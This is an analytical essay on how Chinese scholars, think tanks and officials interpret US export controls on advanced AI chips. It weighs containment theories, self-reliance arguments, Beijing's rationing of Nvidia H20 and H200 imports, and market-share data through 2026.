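Shen and Mo say China seeks power and status through peaceful economic growth, while the United States wants to "lock up" China's rise and make it more dependent. They see the contest as mainly about which country develops and governs itself better. They argue that American leaders have mistaken it for a contest over technology and convinced themselves that they could win it quickly and easily with a few technology policies.

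Chips matter so much in this account because Washington has few other ways to hurt China. In the Cold War its one strategy for dealing with its main rival was containment, which Shen and Mo think it could hardly repeat against a country so deeply involved in the world economy. But the United States can still do real damage by restricting advanced chips, so officials who worry about China do that. A new restriction widens the technology gap, or promises to, which calms the officials and makes them a little smug. It also lets them tell voters that they have done something. But chips are only a small part of the rivalry. As China's economy keeps catching up, the officials grow worried again, and once they are anxious enough, they impose another restriction. Shen and Mo describe the United States as adding to its embargo "compulsively and frequently".

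Scholars of international relations call part of this process securitisation, in which political leaders present an ordinary matter as a threat to national security and so justify measures that would otherwise seem too costly. Shen and Mo argue that Washington now puts its security worries about China ahead of cost, efficiency and markets. They add that chips are so technical that a small political elite can control the discussion.

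The cycle Shen and Mo describe resembles the spiral model, except that reassurance does not help. In their account, Washington's anxiety comes from China's growth, and Washington imposes the next restriction whether China has retaliated or made concessions. A Chinese leader who believed them would see little point in reassuring Washington. Shen and Mo advise Chinese analysts to stay calm and patient, and the government to build better countermeasures.

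Their forecast of further restrictions came true within weeks, but it was easy to make. Washington had already told Nvidia and AMD at the end of August that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China, and Shen and Mo knew that it was planning more. The new rules issued almost every year since then also fit their cycle, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Chips keep improving, and Nvidia kept designing new ones to fall just below the limits, so any regulator who wanted the limits to work would have had to revise them. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade bulletin on the October 2023 changes, the press was already expecting updates at least once a year.

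Shen and Mo were wrong to expect that America's allies would not sacrifice their own interests. They wrote that Japan had refused to stop the toolmaker Nikon from selling lithography machines to China, despite American pressure. But Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, although both stood to lose sales and neither is competing with China to be the world's leading power. American pressure explains part of their decision, but they may also have shared some of Washington's security concerns. The Fudan account barely allows for that possibility.

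### Other versions of the charge

Other scholars reached a similar conclusion but relied less on psychology. On 14 October 2022, a week after the chip controls came out, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, an influential think tank, gathered its experts to discuss the Biden administration's new National Security Strategy. Wang Zhongmei, who directed its institute for international economics, thought American economic policy aimed to curb China's key industries, and to limit its standing in its own region while moving supply chains to American allies. Su Liuqiang thought the strategy still aimed to preserve American hegemony, and that Biden had largely inherited it from his two predecessors. Several colleagues also found little new in the document, but Shao Yuqun picked out the phrase "decisive decade" because it gave Chinese analysts an idea of how long the pressure might last.

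In *Semiconductors*, written for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) surveyed Chinese scholars' writing and found a consensus that the technology contest would be long. Researchers at Renmin University's International Monetary Institute argued in May 2025 that the purpose of US export controls had shifted towards consolidating American technological hegemony and keeping the country's lead. They said this shift had made the controls a tool for suppressing competitors. The researchers described a calculated policy, whereas Shen and Mo had described something closer to a compulsion.

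Xiao Junpeng and Zhang Ting looked to Japan for a precedent. Xiao is at China Foreign Affairs University. Zhang works for CICIR, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips. Washington pressed Tokyo into an agreement on prices and market access in 1986 and imposed punitive tariffs the next year. Japan was a democracy and an ally, so the case suggests that the United States will act against any country that threatens its lead in technology.

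Xiao and Zhang also note that American chipmakers lobbied for action against Japan, whereas in China's case the US government has taken the lead and American companies are losing business. They conclude that Washington is putting technological hegemony and national sovereignty ahead of commerce. But a government that sincerely believed the chips were dangerous would also overrule its companies. The comparison is evidence against simple protectionism as the motive, but it doesn't show whether the motive is hegemony or security.

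Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, gave one of the bleakest versions of this argument in September 2025. She described an "ecosystem war" (生态战), in which the United States is trying to build and lead an AI ecosystem that excludes China. The ecosystem includes chips, the software that runs on them, AI models, and the developers and customers who come to depend on all three, so a country shut out of it would lose much more than its chip supply. Li told readers that they could not "harbor any illusions" about what would be a long struggle. Washington had agreed only two months earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, but this evidently did not reassure her. An article under her own name is not an official statement of the ministry's position, but she probably works closer to the leadership than a university professor does. However, people who work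 for a security service also have professional reasons to assume the worst.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known political scientists, has made a narrower claim. *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023) summarises an interview he gave to China Daily. According to the summary, the policy is meant to hold back China's high-tech projects and disrupt cross-border research cooperation, and is not a straightforward "decoupling", or cutting of economic ties. The summary does not quote Yan directly, so some of the wording may be the reporters' own. On this reading, the US can keep buying Chinese phones and selling China soybeans while trying to keep China out of the most advanced industries.

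### What the rules themselves suggest

Much of the evidence for containment lies in the design of the October 2022 controls. One of the clearest descriptions of that design comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank that considers the controls legitimate on security grounds. Its *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* describes them as a reversal of 25 years of policy. Earlier rules had let Chinese technology advance, but more slowly than American technology. The new ones covered the whole country, not only military users. They lowered the highest level of technology that China's chip industry could reach, and set leading firms such as the chipmaker SMIC back by years. The US government had also usually raised its limits every few years as technology improved. The Biden administration intended to hold them constant, so that China would fall further behind each year.

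In CSIS's reconstruction of the US reasoning, Chinese leaders had resolved by the time Biden took office to make their own chips whatever Washington did. The United States therefore stopped trying to talk them out of it and set out to make sure they failed. The CSIS analysts accept the case for the controls, but their account is close to what the Renmin researchers allege.

Some of these features are stronger evidence of containment than others. If US officials cannot trace a chip once it is inside China, even a purely military policy would have to cover the whole country. Such a policy would also have to lower China's peak capability, since a factory that can make advanced chips for phones can make them for missiles. Holding the limits constant is harder to explain as military policy, because a chip that is at the frontier one year is ordinary a decade later, and a rule that still barred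 it then would mostly affect civilian goods.

The controls have also widened in ways that go beyond keeping up with new chips. In October 2023, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq, BIS created a "gray zone" for chips that fall below the limit but go against its purpose. Exporters have to notify BIS before selling these chips, and BIS may restrict them later. Administrations of both US parties have tightened the controls. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cleary, describes a series of new rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first of Trump's second term. The remote access rule of November 2026 limited rented computing and, as Morrison Foerster explain, also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from a designer BIS has not approved falls outside the controls.

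This continuity between two administrations that agreed on little else is good evidence that the controls are more than one president's whim, but weaker evidence of a single plan. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the remote access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. Many members of Congress thought the existing rules too weak, and the House had already passed its own bill on remote access. Jervis observed that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised and deliberate than they are. A phrase like "ecosystem war" suggests a centrally commanded campaign, but the American record since 2025 looks more like the result of an argument among Congress, security officials, Nvidia and a president who likes making deals.

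### Does the American denial hold up?

US officials have repeatedly denied that they want to contain China. Biden told Xi so in person, by China's account, and Sullivan promised that the controls would stay narrow. Whether these denials were right depends partly on what containment means. Against the Soviet Union, it meant opposing Soviet power around the world while trading very little with the country. The United States and China traded about $690 billion of goods in 2022, a record, and more than $580 billion in 2024, according to the US Census Bureau. A government determined to stop China's growth in general would be unlikely to have left so much trade in place.

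The trade figures are good evidence against the view that Washington wants China weak in every respect. They don't rebut Yan, who never claimed that the United States wanted to cut off ordinary trade. They don't quite rebut Shen and Mo either, because their claim was about what Washington wanted. The two doubted that it would succeed, and had already conceded that economic ties made the old strategy almost impossible to repeat.

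A better defence of the controls is that they serve a military purpose, which US officials have stated from the beginning. When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, it said it was restricting chips "critical for military advantage". But officials have often named a commercial aim alongside the military one. In January 2025, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warned of cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails".

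The licence conditions in the H200 rule of January 2026 combine two aims, military denial and containment. The rule requires checks against military use, and it also limits sales to China to half the quantity sold in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap does not depend on who the buyer is. It protects supply for American customers, and it also keeps China behind in the number of chips it can buy. The approved licences fit neither aim well, because almost a third of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military.

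The relaxations of 2025 are the hardest evidence for the containment case to explain. In Shen and Mo's cycle, anxious officials add restrictions, and there is no stage in which they ease them. Chinese scholars have explained the relaxations in other ways. Duchâtel and colleagues report that Zhang Xin, of the University of International Business and Economics, gave four reasons for the return of the H20. First, the military case against the chip was weak, because foreign experts believed that the Chinese military avoided foreign chips as a security risk. Second, Huawei's Ascend 910C had overtaken it. Third, Nvidia was losing money. Fourth, American companies had already bought large numbers of much better chips, so the H20 would not endanger their lead. Most of these reasons involve a government weighing advantages and disadvantages, and only the last depends on Washington guarding a lead.

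When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break US rules. Wang Ning, who works at an institute under China's commerce ministry, concluded that Washington was changing its method, from denying China technology to denying Chinese chips a market. American statements give this some support. In its announcement of the remote access rule, BIS said it was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology".

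If a new restriction counts as containment, and lifting one counts as containment by cleverer means, then no evidence could disprove the theory, and the word conveys little about American policy. One fair test is whether Washington has ever let China buy the best American chips, and by the end of 2026 it had not. The H20 and the H200 were both weaker than Nvidia's newest products. After the Busan meeting, the White House denied any plan to sell China Blackwell chips, which were then Nvidia's most advanced.

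By early 2026, American policy on finished chips had come to resemble the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had declared over in 2022, under which the United States kept only a limited lead. Policy on chipmaking tools had not softened in the same way, and in August 2025 Washington tightened it for foreign-owned factories in China.

Yan's version fits this record best. The United States has tried to keep China behind in the most advanced technology, but it has not used the chip controls to stop China from trading or growing. That aim is wider than American officials usually admit, but much narrower than the strategy Shen and Mo described.

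### Chips, AI or superintelligence?

Most of these scholars think the controls target Chinese technology and industry in general. Wang Zhongmei spoke of key industries, and the Renmin researchers spoke of technological hegemony. Xiao and Zhang chose Japanese memory chips as their precedent, which had nothing to do with AI. Shen and Mo thought Washington was exaggerating the importance of chips. Li puts AI at the centre, but treats it as an industry with suppliers and customers rather than a race to build one decisive machine.

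Many Americans do think of it as such a race. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that the controls are mainly about AI, and specifically the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He writes that the controls "strangle China's compute pipeline" while investment at home and abroad widens America's lead. According to Harithas, strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule in similar terms. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would protect "America's lead in the AI race", and he called China "our foremost enemy". Moolenaar does not set export policy, but Chinese scholars looking for American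 motives will pay attention to what he says.

In November 2026, BIS titled a press release "BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology". It used the term because Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the federal government (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The "super intelligence chips" in the press release are the same AI chips that BIS had been restricting for years. But superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. A Chinese reader could therefore take the title as an admission that Washington is holding China back in a race to build one.

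Neither Chinese ministry seems to have mentioned the title. The commerce ministry's reply, which National Business Daily printed in full, refers only to "advanced semiconductors". The foreign ministry's answer, as reported in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), does not mention super intelligence either. Chinese writers had said more about the renaming six weeks before the rule came out.

The state broadcaster CCTV reported Trump's order without criticism. It explained that the order left existing regulations and contracts unchanged, and relayed the White House's argument that the old name no longer fit the technology. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the policy scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the change, arguing that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, such as its failure to raise productivity much outside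 the technology industry.

Mei Yang took the change more seriously. In the Greater Bay Area Review article *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), Mei (2026) argued that Washington was turning AI from a field of commercial innovation into a national strategic project. Mei did not think superintelligence in the strict sense was close, and saw much of the purpose as domestic. In this account, Trump wanted Americans to see AI as an opportunity and wanted to keep fears about a future machine from slowing today's industry.

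Mei considered the Super Intelligence Force stronger evidence of a strategic turn. The White House set it up in October under the director of national intelligence, and it includes trade regulators as well as intelligence and defence officials. Mei compared it to the task forces that Chinese leaders use to push a priority through the bureaucracy. The journal's editors summed up the likely result for China as 发展拒止、风险防止, roughly "deny development, prevent risk", with both rivalry and cooperation continuing.

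Only one of these commentaries, by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), linked the new name directly to export controls. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence, and Xinzhiyuan predicted that the definition would shape regulation, subsidies and export control standards for a decade. This was speculation, and all of the commentaries appeared before the November rule.

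Chinese scholars who distrust talk of superintelligence can still find their own views confirmed in American documents. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a US government website, says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it, because whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Li had described the same contest from the Chinese side a year earlier.

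The two ways of thinking about AI help explain why American denials have persuaded so few people in China. An official in Washington who believes AI could soon become uniquely dangerous can sincerely say that the controls cover one technology and leave the rest of China's economy alone. But a Chinese scholar who expects most industries to depend on that technology sees the same controls as restricting China's development.

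## Why do others see the controls as a spur to self-reliance?

Shen and Mo, the Fudan scholars who thought anxiety was driving American policy, expected that policy to help China. In the extracts ChinaTalk published, they argue that the bans will in time push China's high-tech industry to build a sounder base and its own core technologies, leaving the United States with a stronger rival. People who hold this view usually agree that the controls are hostile, but unlike gloomier scholars such as Li Yan, they expect China to come out ahead.

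### How a ban can create customers

The argument starts from the difficulty that new chipmakers everywhere have in winning customers. Before the controls, companies building data centres wanted the fastest and most reliable chips they could get, which were Nvidia's. Their engineers had also learned to program with Nvidia's software, so switching to Chinese chips meant rewriting code and putting up with bugs, which few companies would do voluntarily. Without customers, Chinese chipmakers had little revenue for research and little feedback from demanding users about what was wrong with their products. Their chips stayed worse, so buyers still had good reason to avoid them.

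A US ban breaks this circle by taking away the better product. Companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to buy Chinese ones, and their engineers have to make them work. The chipmaker earns money, hears about the faults and fixes some of them in the next version, which then appeals to customers who wouldn't have considered the first. Software improves similarly, since each company that adapts its programs to Huawei's chips makes the job easier for the next.

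Economists call this the infant-industry argument, which holds that a government should shelter a young industry from imports until it has learned enough to compete. Normally the industry's own government does this with tariffs or import bans, which anger its trading partners and domestic companies that wanted the foreign goods. Shen and Mo point out that in this case the US government was keeping foreign competitors out of China, which gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market while Washington took the blame.

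Shen and Mo expect real obstacles for Chinese industry at first. They concede that the United States could use the time to pull ahead if it managed its own industry well, but they doubt it will. They argue that a ban achieves its purpose only if the target lacks the will to carry on afterwards, and that China has the will. Once the early difficulties pass, they expect Chinese production capacity to rewrite the rules of the industry.

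The controls may do less for Chinese chipmakers if foreign suppliers don't fully leave the market. Nvidia kept selling slower versions of its chips in China, with interruptions, until April 2025, and companies that wanted better ones could smuggle them or rent them abroad. Chinese chipmakers may also be unable to make enough chips for the customers they gain. The controls on finished chips send buyers to Huawei, but Washington also restricts chipmaking tools, which limits how many of those buyers Huawei can supply.

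Protected companies may also fail to improve. In a 2023 CSIS study of China's chip strategy, Gregory Allen explains that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan addressed this risk by tying government support to success in export markets, where foreign customers would not buy a bad product out of patriotism. The October 2022 controls largely closed that route to China's advanced chipmakers. Apple, for example, cancelled a planned purchase of iPhone memory chips from the Chinese company YMTC. Allen grants that China's home market is big enough, and often competitive enough, to put some of the same pressure on companies to improve. But state money had also attracted many weak companies and some dishonest ones. In the first eight months of 2022, before the new controls, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, and the authorities arrested several leaders of the national chip fund on corruption charges that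 year.

### Lu Feng and the market as a weapon

Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, thinks losing foreign suppliers will help China only if its companies start supplying one another. In an interview after the October 2022 controls, he said that China is unusual in having companies in almost every part of the chip supply chain, but that each deals mainly with foreign companies. Chinese chip factories fill their production lines with American, Dutch and Japanese machines, while Chinese toolmakers struggle to find a factory that will try theirs. Washington can therefore stop any leading Chinese company by cutting its foreign links.

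Lu blames Chinese policy for this. For decades, he says, the state paid universities and institutes to match particular foreign technologies and judged them by how close they came to the world's best. This "follower system", as he calls it, produced some impressive prototypes but no network of Chinese firms that bought from each other.

Lu's alternative is to build an independent industrial base, starting with older technology. He says China should first set up complete production lines that use Japanese, Korean and European machines but no American ones, and later replace those foreign machines too. It should begin with 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind the best, and move on to 14-nanometre chips only when the older line runs well. Lu argues that companies build skill cumulatively and that nobody learns to make the harder chip first. Older chips also go into most cars and much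 other equipment. If China became the world's main supplier of them, it could threaten to withhold them whenever Washington withheld advanced ones.

Lu also wanted China to use its market as a weapon, calling it China's equivalent of the "nuclear weapon" America had in technology. If Nvidia obeyed Washington and stopped selling its best chips, he argued, Beijing should ban its ordinary ones too. It should likewise ban ASML's less advanced machines. Such bans would punish the foreign companies and make room for Chinese makers of similar goods, so Lu saw retaliation and industrial policy as largely the same thing.

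Lu overestimated how much Nvidia depended on China. He said that companies such as Qualcomm and Nvidia earned 70% or more of their revenue there, but Nvidia's share was about a quarter in the year before the controls. Its total revenue then multiplied in the AI boom even as it lost most of its Chinese business. Lu's favourite example of a successful national project, China's large passenger aircraft, also has a weakness. The C919 flies with engines from a French-American company, so a foreign government could cut off the supply even if the project succeeds by most standards. In China's plan for 2026 to 2030, the Chinese replacement is still awaiting "verification".

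Still, Chinese policy has since moved some way towards both of Lu's proposals, though that doesn't show that leaders took them from him.

### The plan and the data centres

In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides ministries, local governments and companies until 2030. In the translated extracts in Liao's *China’s Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs along the full supply chain in integrated circuits and other fields where China depends on foreigners. The detailed passage on chips, in Euclera's English version, covers mature and advanced manufacturing, equipment, materials, processors and memory. These include nearly everything the United States and its allies restrict, along with some things they don't.

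The plan also includes better support for "first-unit (set), first-batch, and first-version" products. Under this long-standing policy, the state shares some of the customer's risk in being the first to buy a new Chinese machine, material or piece of software. The government uses the policy to address the shortage of customers, and it does not depend on US controls.

When the Party published its proposal for the plan in October 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that technological self-reliance had become a major development goal for the first time in at least a decade. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the two previous plans had already made it a national priority, so the proposal raised the rank of an existing priority. The new plan has twenty headline targets, for matters from life expectancy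 to grain, but none for chips. A possible reason, according to Allen, is that Chinese officials became much more secretive about such goals after Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan with public targets for replacing imports, caused alarm abroad.

In the autumn of 2025, the government went beyond planning and told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. At least one private developer in the north-west, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, suspended its project before construction began.

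Reuters's two unnamed sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country and did not identify the regulator behind it. The order could still have a very wide reach, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, which Reuters put at more than $100 billion since 2021. The report appeared on 5 November, six days after the Busan truce. Beijing was closing part of its market just after Trump had said that he would let China "deal with Nvidia" for all but the most advanced chips.

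### Why Beijing turned down chips it could buy

In July 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to answer claims that the chip might contain hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied the claims. Officials then discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, citing security. The worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. But security was also a convenient reason to give, because officials did not have to admit to protectionism.

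The H200 was harder to refuse, because Chinese companies badly wanted it. But *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Beijing had turned to promoting Chinese designs by the time Trump agreed to the chip's sale. In July 2026, officials finally told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put the total under discussion at about 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had asked for. Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

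Even this allowance arrived slowly. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses while the government withheld permission to bring them to the mainland, according to Reuters sources cited in CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). The stated reason was that Beijing did not want to depend even more on American technology.

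Chinese officials appear to be rationing foreign chips. They let in enough to help the leading AI companies through a shortage, but limit imports so that Chinese chipmakers still have customers. Lu had imagined such a ban as a way to punish Nvidia for refusing to sell, but Beijing has used it against chips that Nvidia was willing to sell and Washington had licensed.

This also changes the argument that Shen and Mo made in 2022. They saw an advantage in having the United States, rather than China, shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Since 2025 the Chinese government has done much of the shielding itself, and has faced problems that Shen and Mo thought it would avoid, including delayed projects and frustrated technology companies. The government would hardly need to protect Chinese chips if they could already win customers against the H200.

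### How far Chinese chips have come

Chinese chipmakers have gained ground. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, while Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more chips than a year earlier.

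Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, or more than half a million chips, from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Shipments by Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, rose by less than 280,000 over the same period, replacing only about half of what Nvidia lost. Smaller Chinese makers filled some of the rest.

Nvidia's 34% share is puzzling. The company put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero in autumn 2025, down from 95% in 2022, and the first H200s that reporters traced to Chinese buyers arrived only in August 2026, after the period IDC measured. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. IDC may be counting chips that reached China through other companies, while Nvidia counts only its own sales. Either way,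 Nvidia's figure of zero does not reliably show how many of its chips Chinese companies were getting.

Shares of shipments also don't measure how much work each chip can do. Levi Li, a reporter in Taipei (not Li Yan of CICIR), wrote in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) that Chinese makers together had passed half the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. The gap matters most in training because a fault in one of the linked chips can hold up the rest. Inference is less vulnerable to such faults, so a company can move that work to Chinese chips first.

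Not every Chinese chip is made entirely in China. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, depends heavily on foreign machines, and Reuters reported that it could not make enough advanced chips because of US restrictions on equipment. In November 2026 Chinese chipmakers still could not meet domestic demand.

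Even so, the Chinese industry has done better than Allen expected in 2023. He argued that a single Chinese-made tool would be nearly useless without all the others, so China would have to overcome every barrier at once to make advanced chips. Chinese factories instead got more out of the foreign machines they already had and added Chinese ones where they could. This is close to the first stage of Lu's plan, although the companies aimed at advanced chips sooner than he recommended.

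### What changed in 2018, and what changed in 2022

Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance long before the October 2022 controls. In 2000, the State Council issued a document to promote the chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) dates the leadership's commitment to "indigenous" innovation to 2006, and the Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* describes the new plan as the product of a project that Xi began in 2013. The national chip fund and Made in China 2025 followed within two years.

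Allen argues that the ZTE ban of April 2018 was the decisive moment. It led Chinese leaders to treat independence in chips, until then one economic goal among many, as a matter of national security.

His evidence is what Chinese officials did next. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper began a series on 35 technologies in which foreigners had a chokehold on China, seven of them directly related to chips. Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told members of the legislature that China had to learn from the ZTE "disaster". Later that year Xi said that foreign protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, a phrase that state media removed from their international editions. In 2019 the government added $35 billion to the chip fund, which had started with $21 billion, and began to favour projects that would end a dependence over the most profitable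 ones. In 2020 it offered some chip companies an exemption from corporate tax for up to ten years.

By then, in Allen's account, China was already pushing so hard for self-reliance that the October 2022 controls could add little. A senior US official told him that before the controls came out, China's effort to remove American and allied technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten. The official had an interest in saying so, because it meant that nobody could blame the new controls for making China try harder. But the spending and the speeches are on record, and Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, also dates the stronger push to the American restrictions that began in 2018.

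In Allen's account, American policy still caused the push, because the ZTE ban was itself an American export control. But the ban came four years earlier and was much milder, a short-lived penalty for one company's offence. Chinese leaders focused on the power the ban had revealed rather than on the offence.

Chinese companies moved more slowly than the government. They first responded to the danger of losing American technology by buying more of it. After the ZTE ban, they began to hoard foreign chips and chipmaking machines far beyond what they needed, which suppliers came to call "non-market demand". In 2022, after four years of intense official effort to promote self-reliance, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market by its own account. By 2026 its share had fallen to roughly a third, according to IDC.

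So the government was determined to become self-reliant before the October 2022 controls, and most of the customers for Chinese chips came after them. This fits the protected-market argument well, though the evidence has limits. Nvidia has campaigned against the controls for years, and a steep fall from 95% helps its case. The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have raised sales of Chinese chips somewhat whatever the US policy. And since late 2025 Beijing's own restrictions have also pushed buyers toward Chinese chips, so the most recent figures don't isolate the effect of the US controls.

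Jin and colleagues looked for a similar effect in software. They counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them, and compared the periods around major US policy decisions. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power, and Chinese researchers also began to publish relatively more on how to make models run on less of it. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Chinese developers had a reason to turn to open models regardless of the chip controls.

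### Belief, consolation or rallying cry?

People who need the chips have been less enthusiastic about the benefits of losing access to them. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Six months later DeepSeek became the best-known example of Chinese success under American pressure, when its R1 model came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fall just within the 2022 limits, and in 2026 Beijing planned to let it and other companies buy H200s. Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek's engineers to be more efficient, but they still wanted more chips.

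Chinese leaders don't behave as if the controls were good for China. Xi asked Biden to lift American sanctions in 2023, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule in November 2026. But Beijing seems ready to do without finished products that compete with Chinese ones, and to want mainly the components that Chinese companies can't yet make in sufficient numbers. In August 2025, while Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, the Financial Times reported that China wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

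This suggests that the government sincerely believes part of the argument. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong outnumber all the AI chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, and Beijing was leaving them idle during a shortage. Governments rarely give up that much computing power to keep up appearances. The decision supports the view that Beijing thinks depending on American chips is dangerous and that Chinese chipmakers need protection. It is weaker evidence for the more optimistic idea that American bans leave China better off than it would have been without them.

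That idea is somewhat consoling. Shen and Mo didn't say when the discomfort should end, so their supporters can credit the ban when a Chinese chip succeeds and say the short term isn't over when Chinese companies fall behind. Scholars can also use the argument to admit that a control hurts without sounding defeatist, which is useful in China, where the Party has made self-reliance a central goal.

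Leaders also use this view to motivate people. In September 2020 Xi compared the need for independent technology to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons. Chinese scientists completed that programme after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and it is one of the Party's proudest achievements. The comparison presents an engineering shortage as a test of patriotism. But it works only if the audience takes the foreign threat seriously, so officials who use it have no reason to play the threat down.

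The self-reliance argument therefore makes the controls less frightening to some who use it, but not to others. Shen and Mo concluded that the controls were not a disaster. Lu drew the opposite lesson from much the same analysis, and warned that matters would get worse if China backed down. Xi's aims went beyond defence as early as April 2020, when he told a Party commission that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it to deter others from cutting off its supplies.

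The argument also makes American concessions less persuasive. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, a Chinese company that had spent the previous three months moving its software to Huawei's chips still knew how quickly the supply could stop, even if an American official could take the decision as proof of flexibility.

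## Who in China treats the controls as a manageable problem?

Many people in China think the country can live with the chip controls, but for different reasons. Some say the controls do little harm. Others admit the harm but expect Washington to ease the controls in negotiations. A third group, many of them in the chip industry, think the damage is serious and want China to stop inviting more of it. All three can sound moderate from abroad, but the calmest statements often come from nationalists, who praise China by saying that American pressure has failed.

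### Playing the controls down

In October 2022 Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, wrote that the United States was running out of moves. He said that American measures had caused some trouble but had not held back China's development as Washington had hoped, and that as China got used to them, they "aren't that big of a deal", in ChinaTalk's translation. Hu thought Americans most feared steady Chinese growth, which could make China's economy larger than America's within ten years. He therefore thought China's best response was to concentrate on growth and on improving its science and technology.

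Hu consistently calls the American policy containment, so he agrees with scholars such as Li Yan about its purpose, but he disagrees with them about how well it works. Although he is known for threats, his advice was mild and required no retaliation.

The controls were then less than two weeks old, too new for anyone to know what they would do. Some Chinese readers doubted such confidence. When the Hong Kong economist Larry Lang argued that China's huge share of the world chip market would eventually defeat American technology, a popular reply was, "can our market produce technology?"

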